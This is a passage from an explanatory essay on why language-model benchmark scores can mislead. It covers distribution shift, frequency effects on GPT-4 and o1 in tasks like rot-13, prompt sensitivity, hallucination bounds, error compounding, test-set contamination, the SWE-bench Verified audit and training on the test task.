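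The larger difficulty is that Si and colleagues compared a large prompted model with far smaller fine-tuned RoBERTa models, which had 123 to 354 million parameters depending on the test, so size and pre-training data could account for the result. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by both prompting and fine-tuning the same models. The models learned an artificial language from sample strings and were then tested on that language and on versions with more and more of its grammar rules changed. Fine-tuning was better for most models on the original language, but the two methods were almost equal on the changed ones. Prompting's performance again fell less, but only because it started lower.

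Artificial strings are an unusual test because what a model has learned about the world from its corpus helps little with them. That may be why prompting had no advantage there. If so, GPT-3's results under shift are due more to what it learned in pre-training than to the absence of fine-tuning.

Some developers now combine the methods by fine-tuning a model on prompts that contain labelled examples. The choice of examples matters a good deal. *Contrast Matters* (2026) covers four models on tasks that include translation and turning questions into database queries. According to the paper, a model trained with random examples gains little from closely related ones later. A model trained with closely related examples does worse when none are available, and it tends to copy the answers from the examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning also reintroduces a training set, which can differ from the inputs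 the model later receives.

Evidence from images also points to the pre-training data. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned from images on the web and their captions, and it can sort photographs into ImageNet's classes from the class names alone. On shifted photographs it did much better than the line for models trained on ImageNet predicts. It differed from those models in its training images, its loss function and its use of captions instead of labels. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tests these differences separately. Captions, the loss function and the number of images explained little or none of CLIP's advantage. Replacing ImageNet's images with images from another web collection changed robustness substantially.

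This is fairly direct evidence that the robustness came from the data, but weaker evidence about which property of the data was responsible. Variety is the natural candidate, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) mentions an argument for it but still calls the source of CLIP's robustness an open question.

### The argument from ever-changing data

Varied data reduce the number of situations that are new to a model, but they can't remove them all. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, October 2026) builds a general argument on this, starting from ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average along one long run equals the average over all possible runs. The essay takes its example of a non-ergodic process from economics. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. Averaged over all gamblers,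 wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, but a single gambler who keeps playing will almost certainly see it shrink by about 5 per cent a round, because $\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}\approx0.949$.

They argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are not ergodic either, so the past is not a fair sample of the future and the i.i.d. assumption always fails in open-ended settings. Low test error therefore "provides no guarantee as to future performance". They conclude that machines will not achieve general intelligence.

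The statement about guarantees is correct and follows from Hoeffding's inequality. But it requires only that deployment data differ from training data in some way, and the size of the difference matters. If one input in a thousand is of a kind that training never covered and the rest are as before, the distributions differ, but accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. In other cases accuracy falls by half. Both outcomes are possible without a guarantee, so its absence can't be used to predict how far accuracy will fall. Classifiers had no guarantee on the rebuilt ImageNet test either, and their accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points while their ranking stayed nearly the same.

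A lack of ergodicity also does not by itself prevent good prediction. In the gambling example, the odds are the same in every round. Or suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it for ever. One coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The average over all runs is 50 per cent heads, but no single run settles near that, so the process is not ergodic. After three heads in a row, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is the first coin, and predicting heads for the next toss will be right about 90 per cent of the time. Xie and colleagues' corpus has the same structure, with a hidden concept in place of the coin, and their models learned to infer the concept from the prompt.

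Landgrebe and Smith anticipate part of this reply. They say that the gamble is too simple to stand for real complex systems, which lack recurring patterns. But we can measure how regular a given kind of input is, and they accept that language models have captured most of syntax. They also hold that the human brain responds adequately to new situations without preparation. If so, a change in the data does not in general rule out good performance, and their conclusion has to rest on the separate claim that no mathematical model can capture what the brain does. Measuring how test scores change under shift cannot settle that claim.

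They write that flaws in a benchmark do not show that a model lacks a capability, only that the benchmark cannot establish that the model has it. Similarly, a missing guarantee does not show that the capability is absent.

Landgrebe and Smith make one testable prediction, that evaluations with constantly renewed, unseen data will show that machines cannot handle token sequences absent from their training data. In its general form, this is already doubtful. Raventós and colleagues gave their transformers new random numbers in every prompt, and with enough variety in training, the models also solved tasks with coefficients they had not been trained on. Landgrebe and Smith themselves report that language models still achieve measurable, though lower, scores on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data.

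## What next-word prediction imposes on prompted models

Language models do worse on tests whose answers are absent from their training data, partly because of their training objective. A model that learns to predict text also learns which texts are common, and this influences its answers on tasks where an answer's frequency should not matter.

### Why probable answers have an advantage

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) explains the effect with a cipher called rot-13. (Autoregression is another name for next-word prediction.) The cipher moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "owl" becomes "bjy". Each coded message has exactly one correct decoding, which a few lines of code can always find.

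A language model looks for a probable continuation of its input. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate answer is

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})=\frac{P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})}{P(\text{input})}$$

The denominator is the same for all candidates, so only the numerator affects their ranking. Its first factor measures how well a candidate explains the coded message, and its second measures how common the candidate is as text. If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be 1 for the correct decoding and 0 for all others, so the second could not change the result. In practice, a trained network gives some probability to wrong decodings, so the second factor also affects the ranking.

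One of the test messages decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", but GPT-4 answered "own" instead of "owl". If what a model has learned about the cipher favours "owl" by 19 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times as common after these words, the odds for "owl" are 19 to 1,000, a probability of about 2 per cent. If the model had learned the cipher well enough to favour "owl" by 10,000 to 1, the odds would be 10 to 1, or 91 per cent. The better a model has learned the task, therefore, the less likely it is to give a common wrong answer in place of the right one.

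McCoy and colleagues analyse the problem a model is trained to solve, and use it to predict the kinds of mistakes to expect from any system that solves it approximately. They do not claim that a model computes the two factors separately.

### Tests on GPT-4

To test the prediction, the team took 100 sentences from a news site. It made a second set by replacing some of the words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length, and a third by shuffling the words of the second. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the messages correctly when the answer came from the first set and 13 per cent when it came from the third. The coded messages were about equally improbable in all the sets, so the difference in accuracy came from how probable the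 answers were.

Other tasks gave similar results. Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the first consonants of a word to its end and adds "ay". In the last task in the table, GPT-4 had to move each misplaced "a", "an" or "the" back by one word. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51 | 13 |
| Reversing the order of words | 97 | 53 |
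| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83 | 28 |
| Moving misplaced articles | 83 | 2 |

The last row is weaker evidence about the effect of the answer's probability alone, because in that task an improbable answer also means an improbable input. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect with numbers. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time if it was 29. The number 30 is more common in ordinary text.

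Accuracy also depends on how common the task is. The same procedure decodes all 25 shift ciphers, but GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of messages correctly with a shift of 1, 76 per cent with a shift of 3 and 2 per cent with a shift of 2. It reached at least 50 per cent on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and stayed below 3 per cent on all the others. Those three shifts are also the most common in C4, a large public collection of web text. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and online forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers. With a shift of 10, some of GPT-4's answers were famous quotations unrelated to the message, including the start of Hamlet's soliloquy. Bayes' rule predicts this when a model has learned almost nothing about the task, because its output then depends almost entirely on how common each possible answer is.

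Sorting tasks help to separate the effect of a task's frequency from that of its difficulty. GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order, which C4 mentions about 150 times less often. C4 mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted 82 per cent of number lists correctly into ascending order and 80 per cent into descending order.

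These are correlations, since nobody retrained GPT-4 on more text with a shift of 2. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so the counts come from a substitute, C4. The counts also do not explain everything. Rot-13 is by far the most common of the ciphers in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the study, claims only that some tasks are harder for a language model, not that they are impossible. Most of the prompts asked for an answer without any intermediate steps.

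### The follow-up on reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely used model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more probable. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on an early version of o1.

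On rot-13, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers, close to GPT-4's best result, to 92 per cent for the most probable. In initial tests, task frequency had almost no effect on o1's accuracy. GPT-4 had formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 76 per cent accuracy and from the second letters with 3 per cent, while o1 scored 100 and 99.9 per cent.

Scores this close to 100 per cent can hide a difference, so the team made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also decoded a shift cipher better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the answers were less probable. Even when accuracy was near 100 per cent on both versions of a task, as with the acronyms, o1 produced far more reasoning tokens for the rare version.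 A user would pay for those extra tokens, which the accuracy score doesn't measure.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of how probable text can interfere with reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, decoded a shift cipher correctly, but its reasoning text repeatedly included the objection that the output "does not make sense in English". It failed all five attempts at the reverse task, encoding a text.

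### Wording, order and labels

A model that predicts text from the text before it will also respond to details of the prompt that are irrelevant to the task. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) measured this in GPT-3 models given few-shot prompts. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, changing only the order of the examples could move accuracy from 54 per cent, close to chance, to 93 per cent.

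They traced much of the instability to a preference for certain answers, whatever the input. The models favoured the label that was most frequent among the examples, the label of the last example, and words that are common in pre-training text. Their remedy, contextual calibration, estimates this preference by giving the model the same prompt with an empty input such as "N/A". It then divides each answer's probability by the one measured on the empty input:

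$$q(y\mid x)\propto\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid\text{N/A})}$$

Suppose the model gives "positive" 60 per cent and "negative" 40 per cent for a review, but 75 and 25 per cent when "N/A" replaces the review. Dividing the first pair by the second gives 0.8 and 1.6, which rescale to 33 and 67 per cent, so the calibrated answer is "negative". The method needs no labelled data, but it does need a fixed list of answers and access to the model's probabilities. It raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and reduced, but did not eliminate, the differences in accuracy between prompts. GPT-3's developers had already applied much the same correction to a few multiple-choice benchmarks.

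The layout of a prompt also affects accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) varied features such as separators, spacing and capital letters in few-shot prompts. One model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed in accuracy on the same task by up to 76 points between formats. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a smaller effect from 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, where reordering the answer options lowered accuracy by up to 13 per cent.

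The largest of these figures are extremes from older or smaller models. Still, the usual margin of error applies only to the prompt the testers used, and someone who writes the prompt differently may get an accuracy well outside that margin.

Trying several prompts and keeping the one that makes the fewest mistakes on labelled data is empirical risk minimisation over a small family, with prompts in place of parameter settings. It therefore needs the labelled sample that prompting was supposed to do without. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) object that researchers often chose prompts using a large labelled set but described the result as learning from a few examples.

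The union bound gives the number of labelled items needed to compare prompts. For 20 prompts and 95 per cent confidence, 10,000 items keep every prompt's measured accuracy within 1.8 percentage points of its true value. With 16 items, the margin is 46 points, so the prompt that looks best may be one of the worst. Perez and colleagues chose prompts using only a few examples, by cross-validation (holding out each part of the examples in turn) or a related criterion. These prompts were only slightly better than randomly chosen ones and much worse than prompts chosen with a large held-out set.

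A published few-shot score can thus accurately estimate the performance of the prompt it used and still mislead someone with 16 examples about what accuracy to expect, because that person could not have found the prompt. If the prompt was chosen using data from the benchmark, it may also suit the benchmark's inputs better than the user's.

### Facts that text rarely mentions

A model could in principle learn a general procedure for ciphers and sorting, and so no longer depend on how often it has seen each variant, but there is no general procedure for working out people's birthdays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that fitting a distribution of text leads to false statements about arbitrary facts like birthdays, even if all the training text is true.

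Their proof turns the text generator into a classifier. Let $V$ be the set of true statements and $E$ the set of false ones, and let $\hat p$ be the model's distribution over statements. The classifier accepts a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Test it on a mixture in which half the statements are true ones from the text distribution and half are false ones picked uniformly at random, and call its error rate $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$. Then

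$$\hat p(E)\ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the model generates a false statement. The term $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the total probability they have in the text. This difference is small for a model that fits the text well.

Twice the classifier's error rate is the share of false statements it accepts plus the share of true ones it rejects. Each accepted false statement has a model probability above $1/|E|$, so the share accepted is at most the total probability the model gives those statements. The share of true statements rejected is the probability that a statement drawn from the text falls below the threshold, which differs by at most $\delta$ from the probability that a statement drawn from the model does. True statements account for at most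 $|V|/|E|$ of the model's probability below the threshold, because each has at most $1/|E|$, and false statements account for the rest. Adding the two bounds gives the inequality.

A model will therefore generate false statements wherever true and false ones are hard to tell apart. For example, if a person's birthday never came up in training, all 365 dates are about equally plausible. A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how often this happens from the facts that came up exactly once. The share of single mentions in a sample approximates the probability that the next mention will concern something not in the sample. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model straight from pre-training should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

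Despite the bound, a model could avoid false statements by answering "I don't know", which does not count as an error, or by looking the date up. But biographies usually follow "was born on" with a date, so a model that imitates them will supply one. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, although Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. Under such a rule, even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right raises the expected score.

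### Errors in long outputs

During pre-training, the text a model continues always comes from the corpus. In use, the model continues its own output, including any mistakes in it. The more mistakes there are, the less that output resembles the training text, so the model itself produces a distribution shift.

A simple calculation suggests that long outputs will almost always contain an error. If each step goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, a run of $T$ steps is free of error with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. At an error rate of 1 per cent, this probability is about 37 per cent for 100 steps and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000 steps.

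Imitation learning, the study of how to train a system by copying an expert, allows for something worse. A learner may make few mistakes in the situations that the expert reaches but have no idea what to do after a mistake of its own. If the first mistake spoils every step that follows, step $t$ is wrong with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, and the expected number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big]\le\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

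With a 1 per cent error rate, this gives about 0.5 wrong steps in a run of 10 and 37 in a run of 100, so a run ten times as long has about 70 times as many wrong steps. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) prove a similar bound, in which the extra loss compared with the expert grows with $T^2\varepsilon$.

That is the worst case, and the 37 per cent figure also assumes that every step has the same chance of error and that no error is corrected. In practice, errors tend to cluster in difficult tasks. If half the runs have no errors and the other half have an error rate of 2 per cent per step, the average rate is still 1 per cent, but 57 per cent of runs are free of error. More importantly, a model can correct its mistakes. If it repairs nine out of ten before they do any harm, only 0.1 per cent of steps leave a lasting error, and 90 per cent of 100-step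 runs succeed. The length of task a model can manage therefore depends on its rate of uncorrected errors, which the single-token error rate does not measure.

Measurements by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, show that this length has grown quickly. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which does not change the trend much. By May 2026, METR had estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

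If lasting errors occur at a constant rate during a task, the probability of success on a task of length $t$ is $2^{-t/h}$, where $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon. The horizon rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes in two and a half years, so the error rate fell by a factor of about 60. The argument from the exponential formula may therefore fail even if the formula is roughly right, because the argument treats $\varepsilon$ as fixed.

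A model can have a long 50 per cent horizon and still be highly reliable only on short tasks. By the same formula, a model with a horizon of 16 hours has a 99 per cent success rate only on tasks of up to 14 minutes. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks with automatic scoring, where running a program often exposes a mistake. Models may leave more mistakes uncorrected in work without such feedback.

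### What post-training weakens

Reinforcement learning directly addresses the mismatch between human text and a model's own output by training the model on text it has produced itself, including its mistakes. It seems to change less of the underlying distribution than one might expect. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often a trained model's most likely next token differed from the original model's. They differed much less often after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning on worked solutions or on another model's outputs. The changes occurred at a small number of critical positions, including words such as "But" and "Wait" that often introduce a correction. If most of the distribution survives, it is less surprising that text probability still has an effect after reinforcement learning.

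Post-training has reduced the need for worked examples, at least on familiar tasks. Sharma and Chopra gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 short programming problems to solve in Python and JavaScript. The best models solved all of them, and adding three examples to the prompt didn't change any model's score. On such tasks, users can leave out examples and so don't have to decide how to order them.

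The models then had to solve the same problems in languages that programmers invented as curiosities. One, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. GitHub, the main public host for code, lists about 340 times as many projects under Python as under Brainfuck. Even with the language's documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than 11.2 per cent of the problems in any of these languages, and adding examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Rarity cannot fully explain the low scores, because the designers made these languages awkward on purpose and people find them hard too.

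In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave models the same problems but let them work as agents that could edit files and run programs. GPT-5.4 solved 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, compared with 2 when it had to answer in one go from the documentation. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64 as an agent. In one case, Opus wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand that failed the tests, then wrote a Python program whose 24,500-character Brainfuck output passed. The longer output had fewer errors because a program produced it and Opus could check it before submitting.

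When the team prohibited such generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the Brainfuck problems and Opus solved 27. Writing Brainfuck directly was therefore still hard for both models, which had done well by doing most of the work in a common language. Rarity alone does not explain which languages remained difficult. GitHub lists only 11 projects in Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays, and 2,028 in Brainfuck, yet GPT-5.4 solved every Shakespeare problem and Opus did better in Shakespeare than in Brainfuck.

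As the team allowed more test runs, Opus solved more problems, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not make use of the feedback and stayed near zero in Brainfuck. SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real issues from Python projects, would have given little indication of such differences. The six agents in the study scored within 6.6 points of one another on that benchmark, but 88.4 points apart on average across four of the rare languages.

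The tendency to give familiar answers has proved more persistent. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested nine models on 30 well-known riddles and on altered versions without the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The trick is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. The models got 84.9 per cent of the real riddles right and 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. All nine did worse on the altered riddles, Gemini 3.1 Pro by the smallest margin. Most of the mistakes on the altered riddles came from treating them as trick questions.

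Memory of the original riddles seems to be part of the cause. When given the first 40 per cent of each riddle, models could continue up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word. The better they remembered a riddle, the more likely they were to solve it and the less likely they were to solve its altered version. Unlike the models, a hundred people did better on the altered riddles (80.5 per cent) than on the originals (50.5 per cent). The models would have seemed far better than people at this kind of question if they had been judged on the original riddles alone.

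All nine models answered without an extended reasoning mode, which probably affected their results. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested models on altered versions of well-known logic puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 89 of 149, compared with 44 for GPT-4o, which answers directly. o3 solved 48 of the 105 puzzles that GPT-4o got wrong and failed on only 3 that GPT-4o had solved. These are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gain, and o3 still got 40 per cent wrong. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found a similar pattern in probability puzzles. Models were almost perfect on the classic versions, but accuracy fell by over 20 per cent on average when the researchers disguised the wording, and models without active step-by-step reasoning did worst.

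A published puzzle does not always have this effect. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from public logic puzzles so that several solutions became valid, then tested whether three open models still favoured the original one. The share of valid answers that gave the original solution was within 0.6 percentage points of a forecast based on the order in which a solver might search, with a margin of about 5 or 6 points either way. Nobody knows whether the models had been trained on these puzzles. Famous riddles appear with their answers on many websites, and a puzzle that appeared only once or twice would do much less to make a model favour its original solution.

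## How training on benchmark-like tasks changes what a score means

Contamination occurs when test items or their answers appear in the training data, as when a model is tested on famous riddles it was trained on. Those items are no longer held out, so the score can overestimate how well the model would do even on new items of exactly the same kind.

A developer can also train a model on data of the same kind as a benchmark's items without using the items themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and they do not regard it as malpractice. The test items are still new to the model, so the guarantee holds for further items from the benchmark's distribution. But the developer has moved the training distribution towards the benchmark, and deployment inputs may be no closer to the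 training data than before.

Suppose two models know the same facts, but only one has practised choosing among four lettered options. That model gets 65 per cent on a multiple-choice test and the other gets 58. Both scores are accurate for multiple-choice questions. The seven-point difference is misleading for someone who will ask questions without listing any options, because the two models are equally good at answering those.

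### How much contamination raises a score

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of contamination by training small language models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on ordinary text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. MATH is a benchmark of competition problems, and the models had to write out their solutions. Models trained with up to 10 copies scored about the same as those trained with none, but at around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, accuracy fell to practically zero, so the models had memorised solutions without learning how to solve such problems.

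The figure of 100 copies probably does not apply to large models. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up 2 per cent of its training text. They would be a far smaller share of a commercial model's corpus, and the team found that training for longer on fresh text weakened the effect. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

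Memorised solutions were also easy to disrupt. When the team let the models pick less probable tokens more often, scores at high contamination fell by a factor of up to 40, because one unusual token can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised text.

The size of the error also depends on which items leak. Let $r$ be the share of test items that leaked and $a$ the accuracy the model would have had without the leak. If the leaked items are a random selection and the model now gets all of them right, its score is too high by

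$$r(1-a)$$

If 30 per cent of a benchmark's items leaked into the training data and the model now gets all of them right, a model with a true accuracy of 56 per cent will score about 13 points too high. This assumes the leaked items are as hard as the rest. The score does not change if the model would have got all the leaked items right anyway, and it rises by the full 30 points if the model would have got them all wrong.

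Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, report errors close to these values. They compared two 8-billion-parameter models trained identically, except that one was also trained on test items, each repeated between 1 and 256 times. They drew test sets of 500 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, with 30 per cent of the questions contaminated. When the leaked questions had appeared 64 or 256 times in training, the model's score was off by 13.1 points. The error fell to 0.5 points if only easy questions had leaked and rose to 29.2 if only hard ones had. Questions that had appeared once caused an error of 1.8 points.

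Wei and colleagues propose that developers insert some test items into the training data deliberately and keep a record of which ones. The developer can then measure how a model's token probabilities differ between items it has seen and items it has not, and use this to estimate the probability $c_i$ that any other item leaked. A second estimate, $p_i$, is the probability that the model would have answered item $i$ correctly without having seen it. It comes from how confidently another language model gives the right answer. With $y_i$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score is

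$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[c_i\,p_i+(1-c_i)\,y_i\big]$$

If an item has a 90 per cent chance of having leaked and the model would have had a 40 per cent chance of getting it right without the leak, a correct answer counts as 0.46 instead of 1. In the simulation with heavy, random contamination, this correction reduced the error from 13.1 to 1.8 points. When only hard questions had leaked, it reduced the error from 29.2 to 15.4 points. For questions seen once, it made the score slightly less accurate. All the leaks in the simulation were exact copies, whereas real training data can also contain paraphrases of test items.

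An outsider cannot apply this correction to a finished model, because only the developer can insert the items. One alternative is to compare scores on public benchmarks with scores on tests too new for any model to have seen. In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) generate such tests every six months from newly posted research papers. In one task, the model must put a passage's shuffled sentences back in order. A model that does much better on the public benchmarks may have seen their items in training, but it may also just be worse at ordering sentences, so the gap alone does not measure contamination.

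### SWE-bench Verified

In these experiments, the researchers knew which items had leaked and could trust the answer key. Neither was true of SWE-bench Verified, a test of real issues from Python projects that OpenAI published in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reporting scores on it because it found that many of the scoring tests were faulty and that models had seen some of the problems in training.

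Each of the benchmark's 500 problems gives a model the description of an issue and the project's code from before the fix. The model changes the code, and solves the problem if its version passes tests it cannot see. In six months the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

Experienced engineers audited 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For instance, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the issue, so a working fix with a different name failed. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue did not describe. One issue described a single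 bug, but the tests checked all three bugs that the original fix had dealt with. Another 5.1 per cent had other faults.

The 59.4 per cent is a share of the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them. The audited problems make up 27.6 per cent of the benchmark, so the audit found faults in about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 per cent. These faults can make a model's score too low even if no problem has leaked.

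OpenAI looked for leaks by using GPT-5 to question three other models for 15 turns about each problem. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID. This is strong evidence that the models had been trained on some of the benchmark. OpenAI does not report how many problems each model could reproduce material from, or how many points this added to its score.

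The two faults also interact, because a model that remembers a fix can meet requirements that the issue doesn't clearly state, while a good programmer who had never seen the fix would probably fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One concerned Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. OpenAI concludes that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it.

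The Django example is less clear-cut than a memorised answer. Knowing what changed between versions is useful to Django programmers, and OpenAI traced this knowledge to the release notes. It revealed part of the answer only because the test used code from before the change.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4 per cent of the tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1 per cent. Even if the best model passed every sound task, broken tasks must account for about 8 points of its score by the first review's count, or 14 by the second's. Some broken tasks had lenient tests that let incomplete fixes through. On others,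 the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the task didn't state. Faulty tests can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and an audit of failed attempts alone would miss the lenient ones.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on which the research organisation describes the benchmark and its own runs of it, now labels it "Flawed".

### Giving every model the same practice

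Training on the test task can't be detected by searching for leaked test items, and most developers do not publish their training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant data before testing and looked at how the comparison between models changed.

"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" tested 56 base models (pre-trained but not fine-tuned), with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems. It compared models released before November 2023 with later ones, because developers' reports from about then on mention practices that make pre-training more like the benchmarks. For example, Qwen's developers added instructions with answers to the pre-training text, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of data partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

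Newer models may also score higher because their developers used more computing power, so the team fitted the equation

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\text{noise}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $C$ is pre-training compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Accuracy starts to rise above chance when $\log C$ passes $c_e$. $N$ is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. This advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

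The team then fine-tuned all the models on the same data. For MMLU, it used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. Afterwards the newer models' advantage was 0.5 points on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some went from chance to well above it.

Two further experiments support the explanation that the newer models scored higher simply because they had been trained more on benchmark-like tasks. In one, the team fine-tuned only the older models on such tasks and compared them with unchanged copies. The fine-tuned models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 higher on GSM8K, an advantage similar to that of the newer models. It disappeared once both groups were given the same further fine-tuning.

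The other experiment changed the format of the questions. On the benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag, the usual method compares the probabilities of the answer texts without listing the options in the prompt. Newer models had no clear advantage with this method. When the team listed the options with letters, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Their lead on MMLU almost disappeared when the team stopped listing the options. Leaked answers would not easily explain why the lead depends on the format, so practice at multiple choice is the more likely cause.

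These results concern how much accuracy a model gets for its training compute. By that measure, the progress since November 2023 was about a sixth as large once all the models had been trained on benchmark-like tasks. Many newer models still scored higher than older ones because they had used more training compute. A newer model can also need much less compute to run. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, and the two used similar amounts of compute in pre-training.

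Giving models equal practice also removed much of the apparent emergence, in which models stay near chance up to some scale and then improve sharply. Among the older models, accuracy on MMLU began to rise at about $1.3\times10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of pre-training. After 64,000 practice questions, it began to rise at $5.6\times10^{20}$, about one twenty-third of the compute. A straight line in the logarithm of compute then explained 95 per cent of the variation in accuracy, up from 63 per cent. Replacing all-or-nothing scoring, which some researchers had blamed for emergence, with a score that gives partial credit for probabilities did not remove the sharp rise on MMLU.

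### Rankings after equal practice

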